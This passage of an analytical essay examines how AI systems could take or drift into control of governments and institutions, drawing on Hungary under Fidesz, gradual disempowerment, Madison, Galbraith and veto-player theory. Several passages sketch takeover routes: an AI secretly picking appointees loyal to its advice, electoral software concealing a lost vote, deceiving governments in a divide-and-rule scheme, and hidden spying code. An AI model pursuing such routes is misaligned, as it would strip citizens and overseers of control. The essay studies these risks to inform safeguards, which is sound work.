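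An AI system would also need votes, and the persuasion experiments suggest it could change few of them. Fidesz beat the second party by more than 33 percentage points in 2010. The hypothetical campaign in the earlier calculation changed the margin by 0.26 points, or by 2.6 points if it reached half of all voters. Hungarians had turned against the Socialists partly because of a leaked recording in which the Socialist prime minister admitted lying about the economy. An AI system would do better to identify a party that is about to win by a landslide and make itself useful to that party.

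Capturing a government legally might not take a landslide in some countries. In Britain, parliament can change any law by a simple majority, and in 2024 the Labour Party won about 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. A British government that wanted to weaken the courts would have to worry about its own members, the House of Lords and public anger, but it would not need the two-thirds majority that Fidesz had in Hungary.

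Loyal appointees would be harder for an AI system to secure. The people Fidesz put into long posts mostly shared its views or owed it their careers, so they were loyal to Orbán and his party and would have owed nothing to an adviser in the background. But an AI system could influence who is appointed by drawing up the shortlists. Suppose a prime minister asks one to find reliable candidates for 25 posts with terms of nine to 12 years. He will check that they agree with him, but is much less likely to check what else they have in common. If the system chose people who tended to rely on its advice, its influence could outlast the prime minister's without any of the 25 knowing that it had selected them for this.

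Last, it would need time. Fidesz took about three years to get a majority on the Constitutional Court and eight to bring most of the friendly media under one owner. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) draws on 16 cases to argue that gradual change helps a ruler because it divides and confuses the opposition. The other two causes of backsliding in its account are polarisation and control of the legislature. An AI system could be patient, but it would face more elections the longer it took. Fidesz won three elections under its own rules and lost the fourth. A party that faced an election every four years would need about a 97% chance of winning each one to have an even chance of lasting a century, and disempowerment would have to last far longer.

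### What AI would add

Forethought's report on coups treats democratic backsliding as one way a leader could use AI to seize power. It assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and persuasion. The danger is greatest if the leader has such systems and his opponents don't.

An AI system that had read every constitution and judgment could look for legal gaps, like the clause that two-thirds of the Hungarian parliament was able to delete. It could also draft rules that sound general but remove one person, as the rule on judicial experience removed Baka. But Fidesz's lawyers found these devices without AI. Their advantage was the two-thirds majority, which legal skill can't supply. Such skill would help a party like Law and Justice more, because it lacked the power to amend the constitution.

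Governments also have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can audit 2% of companies each year. The owner of a newspaper that criticizes the government will probably escape attention, and a sudden audit would look suspicious. If software could audit every company, the office would find mistakes in many of them and could prosecute only the government's critics. Each prosecution would be lawful, and the newspaper owner might really have made the mistake.

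The most important change would be for AI to replace the officials who can now refuse a leader's orders. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A human commissioner might refuse to sign a false result. But if software counted the votes, checked the complaints and wrote the report, the commissioners might have no reason to refuse, because they would see only a plausible document. A secretly misaligned system would also escape this check.

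AI might also help leaders who are attacking democracy avoid mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived with similar ones that collapsed. It found that in the survivors, these leaders lost their positions because of serious errors, such as major policy blunders, while in the others they mostly avoided such errors or limited the damage. An AI adviser that talked a leader out of his worst ideas could therefore do more harm than one that wrote his speeches. But the leader would have to listen, and one who has spent years removing everyone who could contradict him may not.

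Forethought also suggests a slower effect. Governments that get most of their income from oil tend to be less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that got most of its income from taxes on AI companies might also be freer to ignore its people.

Forethought's proposed safeguards fit military coups better than lawful capture. It recommends that AI systems follow the law, but this would not stop a leader who changes the law first. Its rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests comes closer, but a system would still have to recognise the partisan purpose, and drafting a new retirement age for judges is ordinary work in most countries. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse is hard to tell apart from legal activities such as lobbying, and might show up only across many conversations. It also recommends giving many parties access to the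 same strategic abilities, so that an opposition could find gaps in the law too. That would help against a scheming leader, but much less against a misaligned system that advised both sides.

### How much depended on soldiers?

Fidesz is the best example in this report of control passing without force. It governed Hungary for 16 years without sending troops against its opponents. In 2020 V-Dem stopped classing the country as a democracy, yet opposition parties still campaigned, and critics were more likely to lose a job or an advertising contract than to go to prison. Clerks, judges and police officers kept working for what was legally the same state. An AI system that has money and can give advice, but has no machines of its own, would find this a more promising model than the East India Company, which had to win battles.

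But the people who took each step had support of their own. About 2.7 million Hungarians voted for Fidesz's list in 2010, after Orbán had spent two decades in politics. His ministers and members of parliament wanted the offices they held, and many believed in what they were doing. An AI system would have to rely on a human leader for all of this. It would probably lose that support if voters discovered that he was working for an AI, and even Hungary's captured media could not keep voters from learning enough to change their government.

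Hungary's police and army stayed in the background partly because they had no reason to intervene. Fidesz lost an election and handed over power within a month. In Venezuela, where Corrales first described autocratic legalism, Hugo Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, also spent years filling the courts and the electoral council with loyal people. After the election of July 2024, the council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, while the opposition published tallies from most polling stations that showed he had lost heavily. The council's declaration did not settle the matter. People protested, the security forces arrested around 2,000 of them, and Maduro stayed in office.

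An AI system whose proxy had just lost an election would face the same choice. It could let him leave office and try to gain his successor's trust, which would be easy only if the new government used the same system. To keep him in power, it would need police willing to do what Maduro's did, or software in the electoral commission that kept anyone from proving he had lost.

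## Could people lose control of institutions that nobody has captured?

Fidesz spent years weakening the bodies that could check it, and it still had to leave office when voters turned against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose this kind of control over their institutions without anyone trying to take it. In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit summarizes the argument that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are useful to them, and so will probably serve people less once human thinking stops being useful.

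### Why institutions serve people

People in rich countries can buy coffee on most streets, although few of the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it care whether any particular customer gets a cup. They work for money, and the customer has money mainly because someone pays her to work. In the United States, pay for work has been about 60% of national output for over a century, and household spending is about 70%. People do most of the work and most of the buying, so the economy mostly produces what people want.

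Governments need people too, as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this is a large part of why states built schools and extended the vote. Beliefs and customs also depend on people, because any that ruined everyone who adopted them would tend to die out.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this dependence from the deliberate ways people steer institutions, such as voting and boycotts. They suspect the dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

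AI could end institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI could do nearly every mental task better and more cheaply, there would be few tasks left for people to move to. Workers would lose their wages and the influence that comes from spending them, and governments would have less reason to keep them educated and content.

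People might try to stop this, but those who tried first would lose ground to competitors. Suppose one insurer pays staff to check every decision its software makes, while another checks nothing and charges less. Customers move to the second, and the first has to drop its checks or shrink. Governments face similar pressure, because a country that kept people in charge of its industry and defence might fall behind one that didn't.

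Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did to protect cigarette sales. Even a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

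The first step of this argument is probably too strong. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Votes can evidently protect people whom employers don't need. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows whether votes would be enough if hardly anyone's work were needed.

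### A state that lives on AI profits

AI could weaken a government's financial reason to educate its people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra year of school costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's later earnings by $4,000 a year for 40 years. If the state takes 30% in tax, it gets back $48,000, ignoring interest. Even a finance minister who cared nothing for children would pay for the extra year. If AI did most of the work and the extra year added only $400 to yearly earnings, the state would get back $4,800 and lose money. Funding would then depend on voters or on the minister's conscience.

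Oil revenue already funds some governments, which political scientists call rentier states. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services. They also elected a parliament, but the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth generally weakens democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to weaken people's demands for a say in government, and rulers also spent oil money on security forces. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to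 harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the profit.

Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is generally stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Taxes on AI profits might therefore do the most harm in countries where rulers already answer to few people.

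*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument about oil to automation, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts. Income from AI could be worse than income from oil. An oil-funded ruler still needs human soldiers and officials, while AI could replace many of them as well as the taxpayers. Oil companies also have to go where the oil is, whereas AI companies say their product can be "grown" in every country, as *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out. A company that can run its models elsewhere can threaten to leave, so a government that depended on the company's taxes might listen more to it than to voters.

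*Position* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would also make the state depend on AI for revenue. To avoid this, the government could use the revenue to give every citizen a stake in the economy, with a law that bars them from selling it and lets them spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income of their own, although a later parliament could change the law.

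### No plan and no hostile AI

Every AI system in this account could do exactly what its operator asked. The insurer's software would settle claims and the ministry's software would draft rules, and neither would need any other goal. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to scheme, because companies, governments and individuals would be following their ordinary incentives. Nobody has to use force either, beyond what police and courts already use to uphold contracts and collect taxes.

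For control to drift away from people in this way, AI systems would together have to be better or cheaper than people across most of the economy and the government, though they wouldn't need the foresight and secrecy that a planned takeover would. Today's agents write software well but still lose money running a café. If employers still needed people to build houses and nurse the sick, governments would still depend on those workers' taxes, so the drift might require capable robots before it could finish. These would be ordinary commercial machines, and no AI system would have to turn them against anyone.

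### What governments have handed over so far

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI assistant called Diella "minister" for public procurement, saying it would free public contracts from corruption. In 2026 he was still saying that his government was about to build the new procurement system. According to his account in the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, and supervise the writing of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency adds that people will still make the decisions.

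The economy minister promised in October that AI would be used in procurement that autumn, according to the Albanian broadcaster Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni. Diella has had a minister's title for over a year, but these announcements do not give it the power to award a contract.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella's ministerial title a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. If that is right, people were still in control and were using the AI system as cover.

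Other governments have mostly taken advice from AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The same year, the United Arab Emirates set up an office to use AI in drafting and revising laws. Software was already making some final decisions before then. German law has let tax offices issue fully automatic assessments since 2017, but the software mostly applies fixed rules, and a taxpayer can object and have an official look at the case.

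People still sign nearly everything important, but this is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They expect politicians to keep signing laws while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

### Less important, or worse off?

People can lose influence without becoming poorer, as Barnett argued about AI systems that grow rich lawfully. If the economy grew fiftyfold while people's share fell from all of it to a tenth, they would be five times as rich as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in contrast to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities.

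An online critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether even relative disempowerment would be bad. The critic argues that if AI systems shared people's aims and were more competent, refusing to let them decide could be a grave mistake, much as it would be unwise to leave big decisions to a ten-year-old. This is reasonable if people can check that the systems still share their aims and can take the decisions back. Otherwise, people are trusting that nothing will ever go wrong and have lost control of their future, however comfortable they are.

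### Do owners keep their influence?

The critique's main economic argument is that people can get income from owning the machines as well as from wages. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. Most people might lose their influence, but the owners, officials and company heads still in charge would be human. The critic accepts that this concentration of power is a real danger, but guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

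Beren Millidge (2025), in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, replies with the example of Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players, in many countries without violence.

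Millidge gives several reasons. When the valuable form of capital changed from land to industry, most of the growth went to new firms that the old rich did not own. Investors today would miss out in the same way, because a fund that tracks the largest companies doesn't include those that don't yet exist. Owners also have little practical control over managers who know the business better, and AI managers would know far more than their shareholders.

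He adds a calculation. Suppose that in each round of investment, AI systems manage to keep 1% of the capital that people would otherwise have held. After n rounds, people hold a share of

0.99ⁿ

which falls to a half after about 69 rounds. If half the capital leaked away each time, people would hold less than 1% after seven. Millidge thinks that established owners in past economies captured well under 99% of new value and probably less than half. Faster growth would also shorten each round.

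Readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that most noble families have vanished from view, and that people notice only the ones that kept their castles. Another reader made a more important point about loyalty. The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists who were working for themselves. If people owned AI systems that worked faithfully for them, it would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the capital had also employed that share of the industrialists, all devoted to enriching their employers. People could then keep their share indefinitely. Millidge's leak therefore depends on AI systems that act for themselves or serve their owners imperfectly. He accepts that there is little direct economic reason to build independent systems, but expects some to appear eventually through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

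Ownership could also move between people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company runs the AI and reinvests its profits in local businesses. Without a tax, the company ends up with about 70% of the country's capital, and with one, roughly half or 40%, depending on the type of tax. People still own everything, but the country's citizens own much less of their own economy. The model assumes the size of the profits, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

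### Can voters still change the rules?

Voters and governments have time to react to a gradual process, and the critique argues that they could respond much better once they saw the problem taking shape. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one early response, the shift within a few years from a theoretical debate about taxing robots to concrete discussions of AI taxes among American lawmakers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that growth driven by AI could raise more revenue without higher tax rates, and so pay for better schools, courts and health care. A government would still need a reason to spend the money that way.

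Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios in which people gradually lose control leave out resistance. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a society would be unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. His argument makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would win, and he expects the conflict itself to be among the most serious disruptions.

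Kulveit doubts that formal power would still give people real control. In his replies to the critique, he gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Today the king has neither power, though the authority still bears his title. Presidents and chief executives could end up in a similar position if government AI systems served the institution rather than the person at its head.

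One reader replied that English kings lost their power largely by force or the fear of it. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne to an invasion, and later kings gave up much of what remained after seeing what had happened to others. On this reading, the history is a precedent for a takeover in which AI systems seize a few countries by force and the rest give in. Another reader thought ideas had also mattered, because the best writers were mostly commoners and persuaded some aristocrats that commoners should have more power. AI systems might have a similar effect if they wrote most of what people read, but people would also have AI systems arguing for their side.

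The replies don't explain why dozens of powerful people with a strong interest in keeping control would lose it if their AI systems told them the truth and they could see the danger coming. The critic tried to construct a case in which hundreds of officials and executives fail because they distrust one another, prefer AI that flatters them, and adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. The critic found this coherent but not very likely. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is far more pessimistic. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70% to 80%. Neither estimate rests on a calculation, so they mainly show how much informed people disagree.

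The critics are more convincing about the next few decades, when a small number of governments and companies will probably control the most capable systems. Over longer periods, Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger argument, because each new generation of leaders would have to resist the same pressure and would know less about how to manage without AI.

### How would anyone know it had begun?

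Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would track AI's role in writing laws and whether elections still affect what governments do. No single measure would be enough to show that people were losing control. Wages could shrink as a share of output because a few people had grown rich, and AI could draft most laws while ministers still decided what the laws should achieve.

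A stronger sign that people were losing control would be three changes that lasted together through several elections: governments got most of their revenue from a few AI companies, they spent a shrinking share of it on schools and health, and voters who objected kept replacing governments without changing the policy. If governments grew richer from AI and voters could still change how they spent the money, that would count against the theory.

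Offices could also test whether their staff still make decisions. Suppose a benefits office rejected 5% of its AI system's recommendations in the first year and 0.2% in the fifth. The system might have improved, or the staff might have stopped reading its recommendations. To find out, a manager could mix in 100 deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the staff caught. A reader commenting on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such tests would miss failures that come from the institution's own incentives. Staff might spot an error and say nothing because they feared liability, or report it and wait months for a response.

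The most direct test of whether people still control an institution would be for them to take back a decision they had handed to AI. A tax office, for example, could switch off its AI system for a week each year and see whether the staff could still do the work. If they couldn't, and the office had nobody to train them, people would already have lost control of that function. If the same were true of ministries, banks and courts at once, a government elected to reverse the change might be unable to do so.

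## Can rival centres of power stop a takeover without force?

An AI system that ran one country's ministries, banks and courts would still face about 190 other governments, along with companies, churches, newspapers and other AI systems. Enough of them acting together might stop a takeover, but only if they were independent of the system and of one another.

### Where the idea comes from

The American politician James Madison explained how divided power should work in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed United States constitution. He thought written limits on officials had proved inadequate. Each department of government should have "a will of its own", so the members of one should have as little say as possible over who joined the others or what they earned. Officials would also need a personal reason to defend their department, because "Ambition must be made to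 counteract ambition." For example, a senator who values his own importance would oppose a president who tried to make the Senate irrelevant.

Madison called this the great security against "a gradual concentration" of power, so he had slow takeovers in mind as well as sudden ones. He also thought a large country was safer than a small one, because it contained so many interests and religious sects that an oppressive majority would rarely form.

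An AI system that drew up the shortlists for several departments would have the influence over appointments that Madison wanted to prevent, without any department attacking another. Ambitious officials also need information to defend their power, and one who learns what other departments are doing from an AI adviser may not notice that she is losing hers.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term "countervailing power" in a 1952 chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had assumed that competitors restrained a company, since customers could go elsewhere if it overcharged them. Galbraith argued that when a few large firms dominate a market, the people they buy from and sell to are the main restraint on them. American steelworkers, for example, had a 72-hour week in the early 1920s. The steel companies' power gave workers a reason to form a union, which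 could then win a share of the companies' profits. Large shops likewise grew strong enough to force down manufacturers' prices by threatening to move their orders or make the goods themselves.

Galbraith argued that power tends to create its own opposition without anyone designing it, provided people can organise. He added that this countervailing power stops working when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with plenty of customers can ignore any one of them. The economists Ellison and Snyder later found that large buyers of medicines got discounts only where suppliers competed. A hospital group could therefore bargain with an AI company only while other companies had a good product and enough computers to serve it.

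In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) defines veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. An ordinary law needs only parliament's agreement in Greece, but in the United States it usually needs the House, the Senate and the president. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the harder change becomes. From 1987 European governments gave up their individual vetoes over many laws on trade within Europe, and completed the single market within five years.

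Counting offices can be misleading, however. Tsebelis ignores any veto player who would accept every change that the others accept. When a French president belongs to the parliamentary majority, for example, his power to refuse a decree makes no difference. But the Socialist president François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, which then had to pass the same measures through parliament. By the same reasoning, ten institutions that all follow one AI system's advice count as a single veto player.

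Vetoes also protect whatever arrangement already exists, good or bad. An AI system might have to capture every veto player to change a constitution, but it would need only one to keep a government dependent on it, because that one could block attempts to end the dependence.

### How much does each extra body add?

If an AI system has to capture all of n institutions and has an independent 50% chance of capturing each, its chance of capturing them all is 0.5ⁿ, which halves with each additional institution.

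Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all the bodies share a weakness through which the system can take them together, perhaps because they all use the same compromised software. If they don't share one, the system has a separate 37.5% chance with each. Any single body still has a 50% chance of falling, but the chance that they all fall is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ⁿ.

| Number of bodies | Chance of capturing all, if independent | Chance of capturing all, with a possible shared weakness |
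|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

In the third column the chance never falls below 20%, however many bodies a society adds. With ten bodies, even a 1% chance of a shared weakness would give the system about a 1.1% chance of capturing them all, eleven times the figure for independent bodies. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how likely real institutions are to fail together. But they show that a society with ten regulators may gain more from removing a weakness they share than from setting up an eleventh.

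### Why power usually stays divided

Matthew Barnett, who argued that an AI system would usually rather trade than fight, also doubts that any one system could get far enough ahead to take over. He thinks wealth among people, power among countries and revenue among companies all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have a great deal but one holder rarely has more than 80%. The richest person alive owns well under 1% of the world's private wealth, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output.

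This is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on what is being compared. One reader asked why Barnett left out the distribution of power among species, where humans are far ahead of all others. Governments are another exception, since most control nearly all the organised armed force in their own territory. Barnett's examples mostly involve rivals with similar abilities, so they are better evidence about a world of evenly matched AI systems than about one where a single system has pulled ahead. Control can also take much less than 80%, as Fidesz showed in Hungary with just over half the vote.

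Many AI systems might also act together against people. Barnett replies that developers train many different systems and adapt each one to its job, so the systems would not all want the same things. He adds that even copies of one system might each care about their own fate. He expects AI systems to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could pull back before it went too far. If AI systems learned to act together only after people had handed over control, he would leave that problem to our smarter descendants.

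His critics doubted both parts of this reply. One asked how anyone could know that the problem would still have a solution by then. Another pointed out that people have noticed many harms, such as climate change and ransomware, without stopping them. The second criticism is especially strong when the harm comes with benefits that voters, companies and governments want to keep.

People's ability to notice and resist manipulation also protects them. According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, religions have found it hard to convert adults, who already hold competing beliefs, and have grown mostly through births, conquest or adoption by rulers. The author thinks an AI system could overcome this resistance by influencing children, or by offering people a god that answers their prayers. Influencing children might work, but the system would have to wait decades for them to hold positions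 of power, and parents and schools would teach them other things in the meantime.

One reader of the essay suggested that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power would become more evenly spread. That could happen if the competitors did not all rent their tools from the same few companies.

### Do democracies survive attempts to undermine them?

By some counts, rival centres of power usually stop a takeover without force. Weyland's *Why Democracy Survives Populism* examines 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020, seven of which led to authoritarian rule. If ten countries each faced that seven-in-40 risk independently, the chance that all ten would fall to authoritarian rule would be about one in 37 million.

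Other counts are less reassuring. Panzano and Tomini (2026), in *Unity makes strength*, identified 89 declines that began in democracies after 2000, of which 55 had not led to a breakdown by 2023. That count includes declines as small as 0.05 on a 0-to-1 index of democracy. When they counted only declines of at least 0.1, 25 of 52 had avoided a breakdown. Only seven of those 25 declines had ended, so the other 18 might still lead to a breakdown.

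In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) updated the V-Dem Institute's figures to the end of 2025 and found that 15 of the 28 democracies on its list of declining countries had broken down. They conclude that a democracy in decline is more likely to break down than to survive. But the list covers only current cases, leaving out countries that have recovered, such as Poland and Brazil, and countries that have become stable autocracies, such as Turkey. The breakdown rate may be different among all democracies that have declined.

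Panzano and Tomini also used records of resistance in 69 of the declines to look for what the survivors had in common. No single kind of resistance was always present. The most reliable combination was action by judges or officials together with peaceful protest, plus either action by opposition parties or pressure from abroad. In South Korea, large peaceful protests pushed the opposition to impeach President Park Geun-hye, who had misused the intelligence agencies. Her party split, some of its members voted against her, and the Constitutional Court removed her in 2017. The protesters had no legal power to remove her themselves, and the court could act only after parliament had impeached her.

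Some democracies survived with little resistance, because the leader did not really want to end democracy or lacked the organisation to steal elections, censor the press and keep allies in line. An AI system could supply much of that organisation, which is the main reason to doubt that democracies would survive as often against one. All of these studies describe human leaders, many of them not very competent.

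In *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, Weyland argues that populists destroy democracy only when weak institutions coincide with either an acute crisis they can solve or an extraordinary windfall. AI might cause such a crisis in one country, through sudden unemployment, and a windfall in another, through huge tax receipts. By his account, well-run institutions would still be a defence.

Wealth has also protected democracies. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, cites a finding from the 1990s that no democracy had ever failed in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1975 dollars, the level Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup. He adds that rich democracies can still decline. According to *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, competition between parties also helps democracies survive, whatever a country's income. But rich countries may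 be the first to rely on AI for most of the work of government, so wealth might protect them less against an AI system than it has against military coups.

Democracies that survive a turn to autocracy often don't fully recover. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. Since 1994, nearly 90% of them have failed to hold the level of democracy they returned to for five years. The exceptions, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. One reason is that loyalists of the old government stay in office and can block reform. Sri Lanka's president Mahinda Rajapaksa lost power in 2015, but many of his appointees kept their posts and obstructed his successor's reforms. In 2018 that successor made Rajapaksa prime minister, though this was later reversed, and in 2019 Rajapaksa's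 brother won the presidency.

### A few suppliers behind many institutions

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google said a month later that its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. Many people use both. Ministries, banks, newspapers and opposing political parties can all buy AI from the same few companies, so institutions with separate budgets and leaders may share a weakness like the one in the calculation.

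Institutions that depend on the same software can fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. The failure was obvious, and engineers had a repair within hours. If a widely used AI model had a hidden goal, it might give slightly slanted advice to thousands of institutions for years without any of them having a reason to compare the advice they received.

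*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how an AI system could win over the head of the company that makes it. The author thinks heads of AI companies would be easy targets because they already expect AI to turn out well. AI models write code that runs almost everywhere, so the company could hide spying tools in its customers' systems and gather intelligence on the scale of a major spy agency. It could also reach users directly through its chatbot. But engineers, security staff and outside researchers examine the code, and one employee could expose the plan.

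Buying AI from several companies would help prevent a takeover. A court, for example, could have one company's model check another's work. Competing models learn from much of the same text, so they may share some mistakes, which the check would miss. But two misaligned systems that share mistakes may still have different hidden goals, and one could expose the other to win its customers.

### Capturing less than everything

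An AI system may be able to control policy without capturing every centre of power. If there are ten independent bodies and it has a 50% chance of capturing each, its chance of capturing all ten is 0.1%, but its chance of capturing at least six is 38%. If six are enough, dividing power among ten bodies protects much less than it seems to.

Whether six governments are enough for a takeover depends on what the other four do. If those four refused to use a dangerous system, shared what they knew and sheltered people who exposed it, they might be able to stop the takeover. But if each thought the other three were about to give in, each would have a reason to settle early on good terms. An AI system could encourage this by privately telling each government that the others had already agreed.

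Galbraith described a milder form of divide and rule in business. Large retailers kept manufacturers unsure whether their orders would continue, which was often enough to get a lower price, and they could play one supplier off against another. An AI company could do the same to governments that wanted its data centres. The East India Company went further in Bengal, where it turned a banker and a general against their ruler. In each case the weaker parties might have done better together, but each had its own interests and could not be sure the others would cooperate.

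Madison's argument is therefore incomplete, because ambition makes officials defend their own institution but not others. A judge, for example, may be happy to see parliament humiliated. The South Korean institutions succeeded because several acted against the same president at about the same time, which would be harder against an opponent that none of them had identified.

### Fast and slow seizures

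The chance that an AI system captures every rival centre of power can grow greatly over time. Suppose the system has a 5% chance each year of capturing each of ten independent bodies. Its chance of capturing all ten in the first year is about one in ten trillion. If the bodies it captures never break free, its chance of holding all ten after 50 years is about 45%.

If each captured body instead has a 20% chance of regaining its independence each year, the system will control about a fifth of them at any time in the long run. Its chance of controlling all ten at once is then about one in ten million. If the system can keep trying for many years, the bodies' ability to recover matters more than how many there are.

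| Obstacle | Against a seizure within weeks | Against a seizure over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate states | Strong, because the system must succeed in many places at once | Strong only if they do not all come to rely on the same suppliers |
| Several veto players | Strong, because each can refuse | Weaker, because vacancies arise and a captured body can block repair |
| Elections | Weak, because they come every few years | Strong if voters know what has happened and the winners can reverse it |
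| People's adaptation to manipulation | Weak, because people need time to learn | Strong against tricks they notice, weak against help they welcome |
| Competing AI systems | Strong if they are independent and someone acts on their warnings | Uncertain, because they may come to share aims or owners |

Separate institutions do not always stop a fast seizure of power either. Nord and colleagues write that deep declines in democracy have typically taken about a decade, but they judge that the United States suffered one within a year. Its elections remained largely unaffected, while Congress's ability to check the president fell more than anything else they measured. Under Tsebelis's rule, Congress would be a weak check whenever one disciplined party holds both chambers and the presidency, because the House, Senate and president then act almost as one veto player.

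A slow takeover gives people more time to respond, but there may never be an obvious moment to start. Perry World House's *Toward a Democratic Playbook* (2026), a report on a workshop about democratic recovery, concludes that countries have the best chance of recovering while the damage is early and mild. That is also when action seems least urgent. Hungary's voters removed their government after 16 years, partly because they could see who was responsible. If the damage came from an AI adviser that several governments in a row had used, voting out the government would not remove the adviser.

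A country could help protect itself against both kinds of seizure by requiring its courts, electoral commission and tax office to use AI from different companies. This would cost more and sometimes give worse results, and ministers would be under constant pressure to drop the requirement. But if one office were captured, it could switch to another company's system while the others kept working.

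## Does all power rest on force in the end?

One old view of politics, which can be called the force view, is that influence lasts only while someone can compel the people who refuse. On this view, an AI system with no force could do nothing if an electoral commission stopped taking its advice. The consent view is that even a well-armed ruler depends on the obedience of a great many people, so their beliefs matter more than his weapons.

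The German sociologist Max Weber gave the force view its best-known wording in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He defined the state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. He called force the means specific to the state, which anyone else may use only as far as the state permits, but he did not think that states mostly work by force. Most drivers pay a parking fine without meeting a police officer, but many more would ignore it if nobody ever came for those who did not pay. Similarly, Egypt's creditors had agreements that held until Egyptians rebelled, and then it took a British army to restore them.

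But Weber's definition includes the word "legitimate", and legitimacy depends on what people believe. In the same lecture he asked why people accept a state's claim, and named custom, the personal appeal of a leader, and the belief that officials made the rules properly. So his position is closer to the consent view than the slogan about a monopoly of force suggests.

### Why the many obey the few

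Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, is an early statement of the consent view. La Boétie assumed that real power always lies with the people, who could free themselves from a tyrant without violence if they decided to stop serving him. He thought they rarely do, partly out of habit, because the first generation submits to force but its descendants obey willingly, having known nothing else. He also described a chain of profit, in which half a dozen people close to the tyrant support 600 who gain from the arrangement, and those 600 support 6,000 more. An AI system without force could begin by being useful instead of by conquest, and people who grew up with it might obey from the same habit.

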